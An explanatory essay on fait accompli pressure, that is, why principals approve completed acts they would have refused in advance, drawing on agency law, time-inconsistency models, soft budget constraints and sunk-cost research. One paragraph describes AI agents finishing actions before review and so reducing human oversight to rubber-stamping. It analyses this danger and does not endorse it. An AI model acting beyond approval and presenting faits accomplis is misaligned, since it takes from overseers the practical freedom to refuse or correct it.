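# Fait accompli pressure: why principals approve completed actions they would have refused in advance

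## What does it mean to approve an action after it is done?

A *fait accompli*, French for "accomplished fact", is something a person has already done by the time the people entitled to object hear about it. Fait accompli pressure is whatever makes those people more likely to approve an action because it is already complete, apart from anything new they have learned about its merits. It can arise wherever some people act for others. A manager may sign a contract before taking it to the board, an envoy may sign a treaty before sending it home for approval, or a government department may spend money before writing to the finance ministry. Those asked for approval must then accept or reject something that has already happened, and rejecting it is harder than it would have been beforehand.

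### Principals, agents and authority

The vocabulary comes from the law of agency. In the United States the usual reference is a Restatement, a summary of case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a principal as a person who agrees that someone else, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Authority is the principal's permission for the agent to do certain kinds of acts. Legally, the agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants him to act that way. He also has a duty to stay within that permission.

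A principal can approve an action before or after it is taken, and later approval that has legal effect is called ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) reproduces the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which the law then treats "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Ratification therefore applies retroactively, so that in law the agent had permission on the day he acted, although in fact he had none.

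A principal can ratify an unauthorised purchase without consciously deciding whether to approve it. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, gives the example of an agent who agrees to pay more for some goods than his principal allowed. The principal then pays the seller's bill without objecting. That payment ratifies the purchase, even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the seller that he approves it.

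### The machine

In a hypothetical company, a manager who may sign contracts up to £100,000 buys a machine for £500,000 without asking anyone. The machine is worth £420,000 to the company. He then asks the board to approve the purchase. The seller will buy the machine back, but for only £300,000.

A board can sometimes say that the manager had no right to sign and demand the whole £500,000. But the law often protects an outsider who had good reason to think the agent could sign, a doctrine called apparent authority. Outsiders find it hard to work out who inside a large organisation may sign for what. In another of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a branch manager with no permission to do so hires a builder to redecorate the branch, and the company has to honour the contract because branch managers can normally make contracts like that. Suppose, then, that the seller of the machine dealt honestly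 with someone who seemed to have the authority to sign, and that £300,000 is the most the company will get.

Before the purchase, refusing would have been an easy decision, because the machine cost £500,000 and was worth £420,000. The board could also have haggled, looked for another supplier, or leased. Most of those options are now gone. Under the UNIDROIT rules, a partial ratification is only a proposal to change the contract, so the board cannot approve the purchase at a lower price unless the seller agrees. It can now keep the machine or take the £300,000. The right choice depends on what each option would bring in from now on, but a board might not choose correctly.

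### Why later approval exists at all

A principal could avoid the whole problem by never approving anything late. Few go that far, and they have decent reasons.

The first is that agents make honest mistakes. DeMott (2009), in *Ratification*, a comparative study by the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, warns against assuming that every agent who oversteps is a rogue, since many are mistaken about what they may do. Nobody writes down a permission for each act, and UNIDROIT's rules give an agent authority to do everything necessary to the purpose of the job. Its example is a shipmaster who must deliver a cargo within ten days and whose ship is damaged with three days of sailing left. He may move the cargo to another ship without asking. He probably would not have that authority if the repairs took an afternoon, but the answer is less clear if they took two days, and he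 could judge it wrongly in good faith. Later approval removes the doubt. DeMott points out that this is useful even when neither side wants to get out of the deal, because outsiders with an interest in the contract may want to know that it holds.

Emergencies are another reason. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, controls what other departments spend. Its *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) lets a department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its money, go ahead "at risk" and hope for consent afterwards if the department cannot reach the Treasury in time. The Treasury calls this a last resort. Departments cannot use it if they made too little effort to get in touch, and the Treasury warns them not to skip asking in the mistaken belief that this will speed things up.

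Forgiving late requests may lead people to make more of them. FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, part of the American government's purchasing rules, lets senior officials ratify an agreement that fails to bind the government only because the person who made it lacked authority. But officials must not use the procedure in a way that encourages staff to make such agreements.

Some people do act first on purpose. When Congress was reluctant to pay for sending the American battle fleet around the world, Theodore Roosevelt answered publicly that he already had the money to get the ships to the Pacific, and that they could stay there if Congress did not want to pay for the trip home. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Great White Fleet* concludes that Congress had no choice but to pay. If Roosevelt already had the money, as he said, he did not plainly lack authority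 to send the ships. He exploited the order of events. Congress might well have refused to fund a round trip, but found it much harder to refuse to pay for the return alone.

### The same question at two moments

Now imagine that the manager either brings the board a proposal for the machine in March or asks for approval in June, with the machine already on the factory floor. The directors, the machine and the price are the same in both cases, and the directors know exactly as much in March as in June about what the machine is worth. If they would refuse in March and approve in June, the difference is the effect of fait accompli pressure.

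This definition leaves open whether the June board is making a mistake. The seller's offer of £300,000 is a real part of the situation in June, and directors who respond to it may be responding well. DeMott notes that principals sometimes ratify only because refusing would leave them with a greater loss. Other directors may approve because they find the invoice too painful to look at, which is foolish, but both boards are under pressure in the sense used here.

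The Treasury has turned the same comparison into a rule. Under HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which revises its handbook on public money, it can approve spending afterwards only if it would have agreed had the department asked at the right time. The department must also be taking steps to prevent a repeat, and must submit its late request in the same format as one made on time. Applied strictly, this rules out fait accompli pressure, because the Treasury must not count the fact that the money is already spent in the request's favour. It is less clear whether officials can do this, since they have to work out what they would have decided earlier when they already know what happened next.

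The same letter shows that the pressure can start before an action is complete or any money has been paid. The Treasury wants departments to get its consent before they announce a preferred bidder, because the announcement may undermine its ability to reject the business case. It says much the same about going to market with a proposed contract value. It also objects to departments opening settlement talks without a mandate, because ministers may then be unable to refuse the result without damaging the government's reputation.

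New information is a different matter. Suppose that in May the company wins a large order, and the machine is now worth £550,000 to it. The board approves in June, quite happily. It would have refused in March, but there need be no pressure here at all. The way to check is to carry the news back to the earlier date. A March board that knew about the order would have said yes too. Try the same with the bare fact of the purchase and it makes no sense: "by June we will already have bought it" is no reason to buy a machine in March. (The seller's £300,000 is also news, of course, but it is news about the price of saying no. It has no bearing on whether the machine was worth buying.)

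Principals who decide after the fact very often know more than they would have in advance. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. The principal can wait to see how the market moves, then take the deal if prices have moved in its favor or cite the agent's lack of authority to escape it if they haven't. She worries that this is unfair to the other party, who may have passed up other deals in the meantime. Her comparison also implies that when a principal approves something it would have refused in advance, the approval is weak evidence of pressure unless we can rule out that the principal learned something new. That is hard in practice, especially because much of the information may come from the agent, who has a strong incentive to make the deal look good.

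Real cases tend to be mixed. In 1847 President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist to negotiate an end to the war with Mexico, and later recalled him. Trist stayed and signed a treaty on 2 February 1848. In his letter to the Senate, printed as the Miller Center's *Message Regarding Treaty Of Guadelupe Hidalgo*, Polk made clear that he had not expected Trist to continue as commissioner. He submitted the treaty anyway, saying that its main terms on territory and money were substantially those he had authorised the previous April. He asked the Senate to strike out one article, on land grants, which Trist's instructions had never covered.

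By then Polk no longer liked the April terms. According to the history *The United States and Mexico*, he had publicly called for reconsidering them only three months before, and he told his cabinet that if the matter were new he would think it desirable to demand more territory. This is very close to a principal making the March-and-June comparison himself. His reasons for accepting were mixed. He doubted that Mexico would ever give up more, which would have been just as good a reason before Trist signed anything. He also feared that if he rejected the treaty, Congress would refuse men and money for the war, and a Whig president might then lose what the army had won. And he did not see how his administration could survive turning down its own terms. He had these last fears largely because there was now a signed treaty that he would have to reject publicly. He was angry with Trist throughout,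 but according to American Heritage's *Polk's Peace* (2025), he curbed his anger once he saw what the treaty contained.

### Where the pressure comes from

Four separate factors bear on the board's decision about the machine. First, the £500,000 already spent may sway the directors because they hate to write money off, even the part that no vote can recover (a sunk cost). Second, the machine has become the status quo, so refusing it now looks like the disruptive choice. Third, a refusal would humiliate the manager and disappoint a seller who dealt honestly, and the directors may need to work with both of them again. Fourth, unwinding the deal, which means returning the machine and restoring the earlier position as far as possible, is difficult and would recover only £300,000. Even an unbiased board would have to consider the seller's terms, but giving weight to money that is gone whatever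 happens is much harder to defend.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, can put ordinary people in the position of that board. Some send a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow one specific action before it runs. Answering prompts takes time, so people may be tempted to let the software work and review the result at the end. By then it may have rewritten the files, sent the emails or placed the order. The Restatement treats agency as a relationship between persons, so a program is not an agent in the legal sense, and a reviewer has less reason to worry about offending it than about offending a manager. But its purchases and emails are just as hard to undo as a manager's, and it can finish far more actions in a day. If the people responsible for the software come to accept whatever they find already done, their oversight becomes rubber-stamping,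 which is approval without the scrutiny or the practical freedom that could lead to a refusal.

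## When is it rational to approve what one would have refused?

The board's choice about the machine turns on three amounts. V is the machine's value to the company, P is its price, and R is the recoverable value, which is what the company gets back by returning the machine after all the costs of doing so. In March, before anyone signs, the board should approve the purchase only if V is greater than P. In June, with the machine on the factory floor, it should keep it if V is greater than R. The price plays no part in June, because the company has paid it whichever way the vote goes. (Whether real directors can ignore money already spent is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

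With V at £420,000, P at £500,000 and R at £300,000, keeping the machine leaves the company £80,000 worse off than if it had never bought it, while returning it leaves the company £200,000 worse off. So a board that makes no mistake refuses in March and approves in June. The same is true of any machine worth between £300,000 and £500,000. The board should refuse a machine worth £250,000 at both dates and approve one worth £550,000 at both.

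The width of the range equals the part of the price that the company can't recover. If the seller offered a full refund, there would be no range. If the company could neither return nor resell the machine, the board should keep a £500,000 machine that was worth only £10,000 to the company. If removing the machine cost money, the board should keep even one that did slightly more harm than good.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that finds out whether a merger or an oil well is harmful only after allowing it, when undoing it is costly. The regulator should reverse its decision only if the harm still to come is greater than the cost of reversal. If a well will do £80 million of further damage and would cost £100 million to dismantle, the regulator should let it stay, although in hindsight it should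 have refused permission.

Now suppose the machine's seller offers £450,000 instead of £300,000. Returning it loses £50,000 and keeping it still loses £80,000, so the board should send it back. If the directors keep it anyway, the cost of returning the machine can't be the reason. They may hate writing off the money or prefer to leave things as they are.

They may also have a respectable reason, which is that returning the machine would damage relationships the company needs. If the cost of that damage is C, the board should keep the machine when V is greater than R minus C. With R at £450,000, C has to be more than £30,000 to justify keeping it. That could easily be true if the manager would resign or the seller supplies other parts of the factory. But the board has to estimate C itself, and if it wants to approve, it can probably always arrive at a high enough figure.

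### The manager learns the rule

The June decision is right considered by itself, but the manager can make the same calculation. Once he sees that the board will keep any machine worth more than £300,000, he has no reason to bring it a proposal that it would turn down in March, so he takes only the good proposals to the board and signs the doubtful ones himself.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once people do, the sensible response is to protect the houses with dams and levees, despite the expense. People foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. If people knew that the government would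 never do so, they would live somewhere else.

Kydland and Prescott state that the government in this example may take the whole future into account at every step and still end up with the worse result. Their two-period version shows why. A policymaker who chooses the second-period policy when the second period arrives correctly takes everyone's earlier decisions as given, since they are in the past. But people based those decisions partly on what they expected the policy to be. A policymaker who could fix the later policy at the start would also count its effect on those earlier decisions, which is the only difference between the two calculations.

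The June board leaves out the same term. Refusing costs it £120,000 more than approving, because it loses £200,000 instead of £80,000. Each further purchase of the same kind would cost another £80,000. If refusing prevents one such purchase, the board ends up £40,000 worse off, and if it prevents two, £40,000 better off. A refusal costs V minus R and each purchase it prevents saves P minus V, so refusing in order to deter later purchases makes more sense the worse the original purchase was. For a machine worth £490,000, refusing costs £190,000 and has to prevent more than 19 similar purchases to come out ahead. For one worth £320,000, it costs £20,000, and preventing a single repeat saves £180,000.

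A cheaper method is to keep the machine and punish the manager. The law allows this to some extent. Full ratification would release the principal's claims against the agent and restore any commission he was due, but DeMott notes that legal systems tend to soften this effect. A company that can dock the manager's bonus or dismiss him doesn't need to lose another £120,000 to show its disapproval. This seems the better policy wherever it works, but it works badly when only the manager can get the machine running, because the board then has as much reason to forgive him as it had to keep the machine.

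### Making the threat believable

If the manager believes the directors' threat to refuse, he never buys the machine, and they lose nothing by making it. But he has good reason not to believe it. The directors can announce in January that they will return anything bought without permission, yet in June they will still be comparing £420,000 with £300,000.

The directors might hope to build a reputation for toughness, but game theorists found this surprisingly hard to justify. Suppose everyone knows that the manager will have exactly ten chances to overspend before he retires. Refusing the tenth purchase would deter nobody, so the board keeps whatever he has bought. He knows this in advance, so refusing the ninth wouldn't deter him from the tenth, and the board has no reason to refuse the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier purchase, back to the first. Reinhard Selten had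 found this result for a chain store facing a series of local competitors. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want to his model. Toughness towards early challengers can then be worthwhile because it deters later ones. In the machine case, the manager has only to suspect that these directors might rather lose £200,000 than be taken for granted. Ordinary directors then have a reason to act as if they would, at least while he has plenty of purchases ahead of him.

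A principal can also make a threat more believable by knowing less. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that when a principal can get information about an agent's performance more easily, it may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives. Suppose the directors have never inspected the machine and know only that machines bought without their approval are worth £250,000 on average. They will then want to return it for £300,000 anyway. If they read an engineer's report valuing this one at £420,000, they will want to keep it. The drawback of not knowing is that the board will sometimes send back an excellent machine.

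Under the Treasury rule described earlier, late requests succeed only if officials would have agreed at the right time. This is more lenient than refusing every late request, because officials can still make allowance for honest mistakes and real emergencies. But outsiders can't easily check whether officials are following the rule, so a flat ban, though cruder, is easier to believe. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that anyone can see whether a regulator has reversed an earlier approval, but that the standard it applied is a matter of judgement and could quietly shift.

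### Banks and half-finished projects

A bank faces the board's problem when a borrower comes back with a half-finished project and asks for more money. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models this situation to explain the "soft budget constraint", the economist János Kornai's term for how socialist states kept covering their enterprises' losses. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines a budget as soft when an enterprise can get more money afterwards than its funder would have thought efficient beforehand.

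In the model, every project needs one unit of capital per period, say £1 million a year. Good projects finish in one year and make a profit, while poor ones take two years. The entrepreneur knows which kind he has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first £1 million. If it then stops a poor project, it recovers nothing and loses the £1 million. If it can instead lend a second £1 million to finish the project and collect £1.5 million, after paying for its own supervision of the work, it loses only £500,000 in total. The bank would have refused to lend £2 million for a return of £1.5 million, but once the first £1 million is spent, it gains by lending another £1 million for that return. The same is true of any return between £1 million and £2 million.

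The bank has since learned that the project is poor, which counts against lending, and it would have refused at the start had it known this. Only the half that is already built can explain why it now agrees. This is therefore a very clear case of fait accompli pressure, even though the borrower has stayed within the terms of his loan.

Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the entrepreneur gains from a completed project, through perks or reputation, and loses out if the bank stops it halfway. He would therefore not apply for a loan if he expected the bank to stop the project. The bank would like to threaten to do so, but they call this threat "incredible". A state lender that also counts the entrepreneur's private gains does even worse, because it will finish some projects that a profit-seeking bank would abandon.

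Their remedy is to split the money between two banks with £1 million each. The original lender can't pay for the second year, so it has to bring in the other bank and give it a share of the proceeds. The second bank can't see how carefully the original lender has supervised the project, and the original lender supervises less because it no longer keeps the full reward. The finished project may then bring in only £900,000 instead of £1.5 million, so lending another £1 million to complete it makes no sense. Because the banks have become worse at rescuing projects, their threat to refuse more money is believable, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stay away.

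The same arrangement also stops good projects that are slow. In a fuller version of the model, some two-year projects are very profitable, but after one year nobody can tell them from the poor ones. Small banks refuse to continue with either, so capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with modest returns. The economy can settle into this pattern even when large banks and long projects would leave everybody better off. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that the first pattern fits British and American finance and the second fits German and Japanese finance, but they haven't tested this. The model also assumes, as Maskin admits, that a single large bank can't gain a reputation for stopping bad projects, and it doesn't explain why.

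### Two lawmakers and an agency

The bank is a single decision-maker with one set of interests. But many principals are groups, and a group can be unable to undo an action even when it would lose nothing by doing so.

Imagine two lawmakers, who must both agree before any law can change, setting the strictness of a pollution rule on a scale from 0 to 10. One is from a mining district and wants a 2, and the other is from a city and wants an 8. Each likes a rule less the further it is from his favourite. They compromise on a 5 and pass it into law, but the agency they put in charge enforces a 7.

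The agency has moved the rule from 5 to 7, and the mining member wants to return to the compromise of 5. The city member doesn't, because 7 is one point from his favourite and 5 is three points away. Reversal needs both votes, so the 7 stays. The mining member would have blocked the move if the agency had asked permission first. Neither man has changed his mind or made an error. Because either member can veto a reversal, the agency can safely pick anything between 2 and 8.

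If the agency goes further and enforces a 9.5, both lawmakers want a milder rule. But 9.5 is only 1.5 points from the city member's favourite, 8, so he'll reject anything below 6.5. They will settle somewhere between 6.5 and 8, so they can't get back to 5 even though they agree that the agency has gone too far.

This simplifies an argument that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast made in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) about the House, the Senate and the President, each of whom can block a bill. The article also works through a three-member legislature that decides by majority. There the agency's move breaks up the majority that passed the original law, and a different pair of members forms a new one around a different policy. Being able to see everything the agency does doesn't help the lawmakers in this example. The article acknowledges that the result depends on the game being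 played only once. An agency that has to come back for its budget every year has more to fear than one that never sees the lawmakers again.

McCubbins and colleagues apply the argument to American air pollution law. After Congress passed major amendments in 1970, courts required the government to stop air quality in clean areas from getting significantly worse. McCubbins and colleagues treat this as a change lawmakers had not anticipated, and conclude that they could not restore their original bargain because too many of them now preferred the new policy. Congress was in the same position as if an agency, rather than the courts, had made the change.

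Punishing the agency afterwards takes the same votes as reversing its action. In an article two years earlier, the three had argued that politicians use administrative procedures to steer agencies without watching them. The 1989 article adds that procedures can stop an agency from presenting a fait accompli. Under formal rulemaking, an American agency has to announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing at which people can cross-examine witnesses, and produce a record of evidence for its decision. People usually complain about the delay, but it lets lawmakers object while the old policy is still in force and before the new one has gathered supporters. Lawmakers can also agree on such procedures in advance, when neither side knows which way the agency will lean and both stand to lose if it leans the wrong way.

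### What the principal learns by waiting

A board would often be wrong to rule out late approval entirely, even though the problems described above make it look like a trap. V is usually a guess in March, and by June the board can estimate it more accurately.

DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option. The right has value even if the principal never uses it. A principal who can walk away without paying anything may gain from an agent who oversteps. The board can still reconsider the machine purchase, but the seller can hold the company to the contract, and getting out would cost £200,000.

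Whether the board should allow a purchase can depend on how much the company would lose by reversing it. Suppose the company can discover the machine's value only by using it, and the machine is equally likely to be worth £300,000 or £640,000. The average is £470,000, so the board should refuse to pay £500,000 if the machine can't be returned. If the seller will buy it back for £450,000, the company has an equal chance of keeping the machine and gaining £140,000 or returning it and losing £50,000. The average gain is £45,000, so the board should let the purchase go ahead. If the seller will pay only £300,000, the company loses £30,000 on average and the board should refuse. The company breaks even on average at a buy-back price of £360,000.

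Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove this in general. A regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and the cost of undoing it exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when the future matters more, because the regulator has longer to use what it learns, and when the possible outcomes are more spread out. For example, if the machine were worth either £200,000 or £740,000, the average would still be £470,000, but trying it with a £450,000 buy-back would now gain £95,000 on average.

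A binding promise to refuse gives this up. If an unauthorised machine turns out to be worth £640,000 and the seller will pay only £300,000 for it, sending it back costs the company £340,000, more than it would save by preventing four £80,000 mistakes. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that when a firm has to pay for any reversal, the threat of one can stop it from doing things that would on average have been profitable for the firm and good for everyone else. In some of those cases the regulator does better by promising not to look again. A shipmaster who would have to pay personally for a transfer that the owner later rejected might likewise let the cargo rot.

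Whether a principal should commit to refusing depends on who is acting and why. The option of deciding afterwards is worth keeping if agents mostly overstep by mistake or because they know something useful. It isn't worth much if they overstep because they expect forgiveness, particularly as they can influence how hard their actions are to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a firm which can choose how hard its project will be to undo makes it harder than is good for society. They point to Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company, making a break-up harder.

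The manager can also make approval rational by reducing what the seller will pay to take the machine back. If the seller offers £450,000, the board should return the machine and lose £50,000. But if the manager has it bolted to the floor and modified before the June meeting, so that the seller will pay only £300,000, the same directors, reasoning just as carefully, should keep it and lose £80,000.

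## Do costs already paid sway the approver?

When the seller offers £450,000 for the machine, the board is £30,000 better off returning it than keeping it. That would still be true if the manager had paid £600,000 instead of £500,000, because the loss from either choice would grow by the same £100,000. Directors who would return the machine if it had cost £500,000 but keep it if it had cost £600,000 are making a mistake.

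Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect. People become more likely to stick with something once they have spent money, time or effort on it. The directors would be right to care about the price if it were evidence of the machine's quality. A fair test therefore has to change what people have already spent and nothing else, which is hard to arrange.

### Planes and theatre tickets

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that ordinary radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students imagined that an employee had just suggested developing the plane for $1 million, and only 10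 of them would start the project.

When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success, those with money already in it averaged 41 out of 100, and those without averaged 34. A board could likewise follow the right rule, honestly comparing the machine's value with the refund, and still go wrong because the directors had talked themselves into too high a value.

Arkes and Blumer think people carry on because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. They also draw on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, each further pound lost hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot will risk a little more for a chance of getting it all back. People also particularly dislike a loss that is certain. Returning the machine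 makes a £50,000 loss certain, while keeping it lets the directors hope that it will earn back its price. They can hope for this only if the machine's value is uncertain. If everyone knows that it is worth exactly £420,000, keeping it means a certain and larger loss.

Arkes and Blumer also tested this with real money. They randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre either the normal $15 or $2 or $7 less. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 group. Yet everyone had already paid by then, so the price was no reason to attend a play or stay at home.

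This result is less certain than its fame suggests. After Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the difference reaches the usual level of significance only in a test for an effect in one direction. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent. In the second half of the season, the groups didn't differ significantly.

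Later research gives better evidence for the effect. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. Roughly, the typical person who had sunk a lot of money was keener to persist than 69% of those who had sunk little or none. But the results varied widely, and some studies found no effect. In a large field experiment in Zambia, for example, households that had paid more for a water purifying solution didn't use more of it.

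Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to do much to help people ignore them. Arkes and Blumer gave one of their questions to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and those students did no better than psychology students. Roth and colleagues also found that familiarity with economics didn't reliably protect people from the effect, so a finance director may not keep a board from making this mistake.

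### Spending or finishing?

The plane experiment has a flaw that matters for completed actions. The students who wanted to carry on could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while those who refused to start could get only a $1 million plane for the same money. Arkes and Blumer saw that the cheaper plane might sound inferior, so they repeated the fresh proposal with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 said yes. But those students would have had to pay the whole $10 million. Nobody without sunk costs was offered the better plane for $1 million, and if it was worth more than that, finishing it was sensible.

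The same doubt applies to Arkes and Blumer's example of a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that when they objected there would already be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational. It is if people would finish the plants only because of the money already spent, but they may also have the same good reason to continue as the bank with the half-finished project.

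People may also continue a project because they like finishing things. The more a company has spent on a project, the nearer the project usually is to completion, so either fact could explain why managers continue. Boehne and Paese (2000) separated the two and found that nearness to completion had a strong effect and money spent had almost none. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, concluded from 340 people's answers that both matter.

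With a completed action there is nothing left to finish. An urge to complete things might help to explain why Congress paid for the fleet's trip home, but it can't explain why a board keeps a machine that is already installed and running. If Boehne and Paese are right, much of the effect in the classic experiments would disappear once the work was done. (The directors might perhaps see their own approval as the last step of the purchase, especially if the manager brings them papers with only one signature missing.)

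Roth and colleagues' figures suggest that some effect would remain. They separated decisions about continuing a project from decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations for continuing a project and 0.58 for using a purchase, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Someone holding a theatre ticket has no project to complete, so a wish to finish things can't fully explain the effect. They also found that the effect fades over time for purchases. A board that hears about the machine a year late may feel the waste less than one that hears the next morning.

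### Someone else's money

The students in the plane story were asked to imagine they had made the investment themselves. Directors who receive a late request are judging a purchase somebody else made, so they may find it easier to be detached.

In another version, Arkes and Blumer only asked students for their opinion about a company called Acme Airlines. Of the 58 students asked whether Acme should finish its plane, 37 said yes, while only 2 of the 37 asked whether it should start one did. Distance from the decision lowered support for finishing from 85% in the original story to 64%, but that was still far above the 5% support for starting.

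Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, tested this in eight experiments with 6,076 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one scenario, in which the participant takes a slice of cheesecake at a shared meal and is full after a couple of bites. Either the participant or a friend had bought the cake. Across the experiments, Olivola varied how much had been invested and by whom, and found that people honoured other people's sunk costs as well as their own. The effect did not depend on how close they were to the person who had made the investment, or on whether that person would see their choice.

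*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two experiments in which people persisted more at a real task after a partner had put in effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, though there is some dispute about the effect of being watched. They may have wanted to look reliable, which is a separate pressure from sunk costs. In four experiments with 1,481 people, De Mattei and Michael found that another person's effort could increase persistence even more than one's own. They found no sign that it mattered whether the two people had made the original decision together. If it doesn't matter, a board that never discussed the machine in March could still be swayed by the costs already paid, even though it had no part in the purchase.

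Older research seems to point the other way. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had 240 business students act as financial officers of an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, and others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The originally chosen division got its largest share when the students had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw argued that people keep spending to justify their own decisions. A principal who had no say in the first decision has no such decision to justify.

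The finding has held up only in part. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study with 365 people, who simply put more money into the more promising division. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated it with 400. People did favour a division more if they had chosen it themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, the opposite of Staw's result, and responsibility mattered no more after bad news than after good news. When the chosen division had done badly, people who had chosen it gave it $8.4 million of the $20 million and people who had inherited the choice gave it $7 million, so both groups put most of the new money elsewhere.

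These results don't really contradict Olivola's. Staw varied who had made the decision, but the company had spent $10 million in every version. So his experiment can't show that people ignore money spent by others, only that they are less attached to other people's choices than to their own. A board may feel some pull from the manager's spending, while the manager feels a stronger one.

Companies sometimes try to use this by having different people make the first decision and the later one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the idea in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support. Separating the decisions may fail if the two people are too close. In four experiments reported in *Vicarious entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found that feeling psychologically connected to the first decision-maker led the second to invest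 further. This seems to conflict with Olivola's finding that closeness made no difference, though feeling connected to someone who made a decision is perhaps different from being close to someone who paid for a cake. Directors who hired the manager and have praised him for years might well feel that his purchase is partly theirs.

The manager can also pass his own bias on to the board. Schultze (2012) found that people responsible for starting a course of action judged later information about it too favourably, and that this partly explained why they kept investing. If the manager writes the report on the machine, the board may approve the machine based on a figure he sincerely believes but that is £40,000 too high.

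### When the cost is a wrong

Sunk costs can change what people think is right as well as what they think is worth doing. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine developing a medicine by running fatal experiments on monkeys, when a competitor had just brought out a better and cheaper cure. In one version they had already killed 900 monkeys and needed to kill another 100 to finish. In the other they had killed none, and the whole project needed 100. People were more willing to kill the 100 monkeys if 900 were already dead. They were also more willing to bulldoze 100 homes for a highway that a better plan had made unnecessary if they had already bulldozed 900.

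Meyers and colleagues then asked other people how morally acceptable it would be to go ahead. In each story, people rated it about a third of a standard deviation more acceptable after the earlier killing or demolition. It isn't obvious why, since the next 100 families lose their homes either way and by then nobody needs the road. Across all the experiments, Meyers and colleagues excluded about a third of the people they recruited for failing comprehension questions, so the size of the effect in a less attentive public is uncertain. The stories also share the plane experiment's flaw, because after the earlier demolition, destroying 100 more homes would finish a road ten times as long.

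Sunk costs can sway people less when continuing would harm someone else. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, used a story about someone who takes a niece and nephew to a film. Having paid $50 for the tickets made people more willing to stay when the film was merely boring, but this effect was much smaller when the film terrified one of the children. The difference appeared in two of their three experiments. Hamzagic and Krettenauer (2025), in *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect*, report a similar reduction when continuing would be dishonest or unfair.

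The two sets of results may be compatible. The babysitter has spent only money and would be harming someone for the first time. In the monkey and highway stories, the past cost is a harm of the same kind as the one still to come, and stopping the highway means conceding that 900 families lost their homes for nothing. If this difference explains the results, a principal would be more likely to balk at an agent's overspending when approval meant wronging somebody new than when the agent had already done most of the wrong. Nobody in these studies judged an agent's conduct, so this is an extrapolation.

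### The wish to do something

Some behaviour attributed to sunk costs may have another cause. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, start from the inaction effect, in which people expect to regret doing nothing after a bad result. A football coach who has just lost a match, for example, feels he ought to change the team. In the plane story, the bad news is the rival's plane. If investing more looks like taking action, people may invest for that reason and not because of the money already spent.

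In four experiments, Feldman and Wong gave everyone a similar failing project with the same amount of money already spent. Some people had to act to release the next budget or the project would close, while others had to act to stop the project or it would continue. In the first experiment, people who had to act to continue rated their willingness to proceed at 57 out of 100, compared with 40 for those who had to act to stop. The difference averaged 0.37 standard deviations across the four experiments. Feldman and Wong point out that all four used a single scenario.

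It is less clear that this explains the original result. When Feldman and Wong left the wording as vague as Arkes and Blumer's, 79 of 101 people in one experiment thought the project would go ahead if they did nothing, so they probably didn't see continuing as the bold choice.

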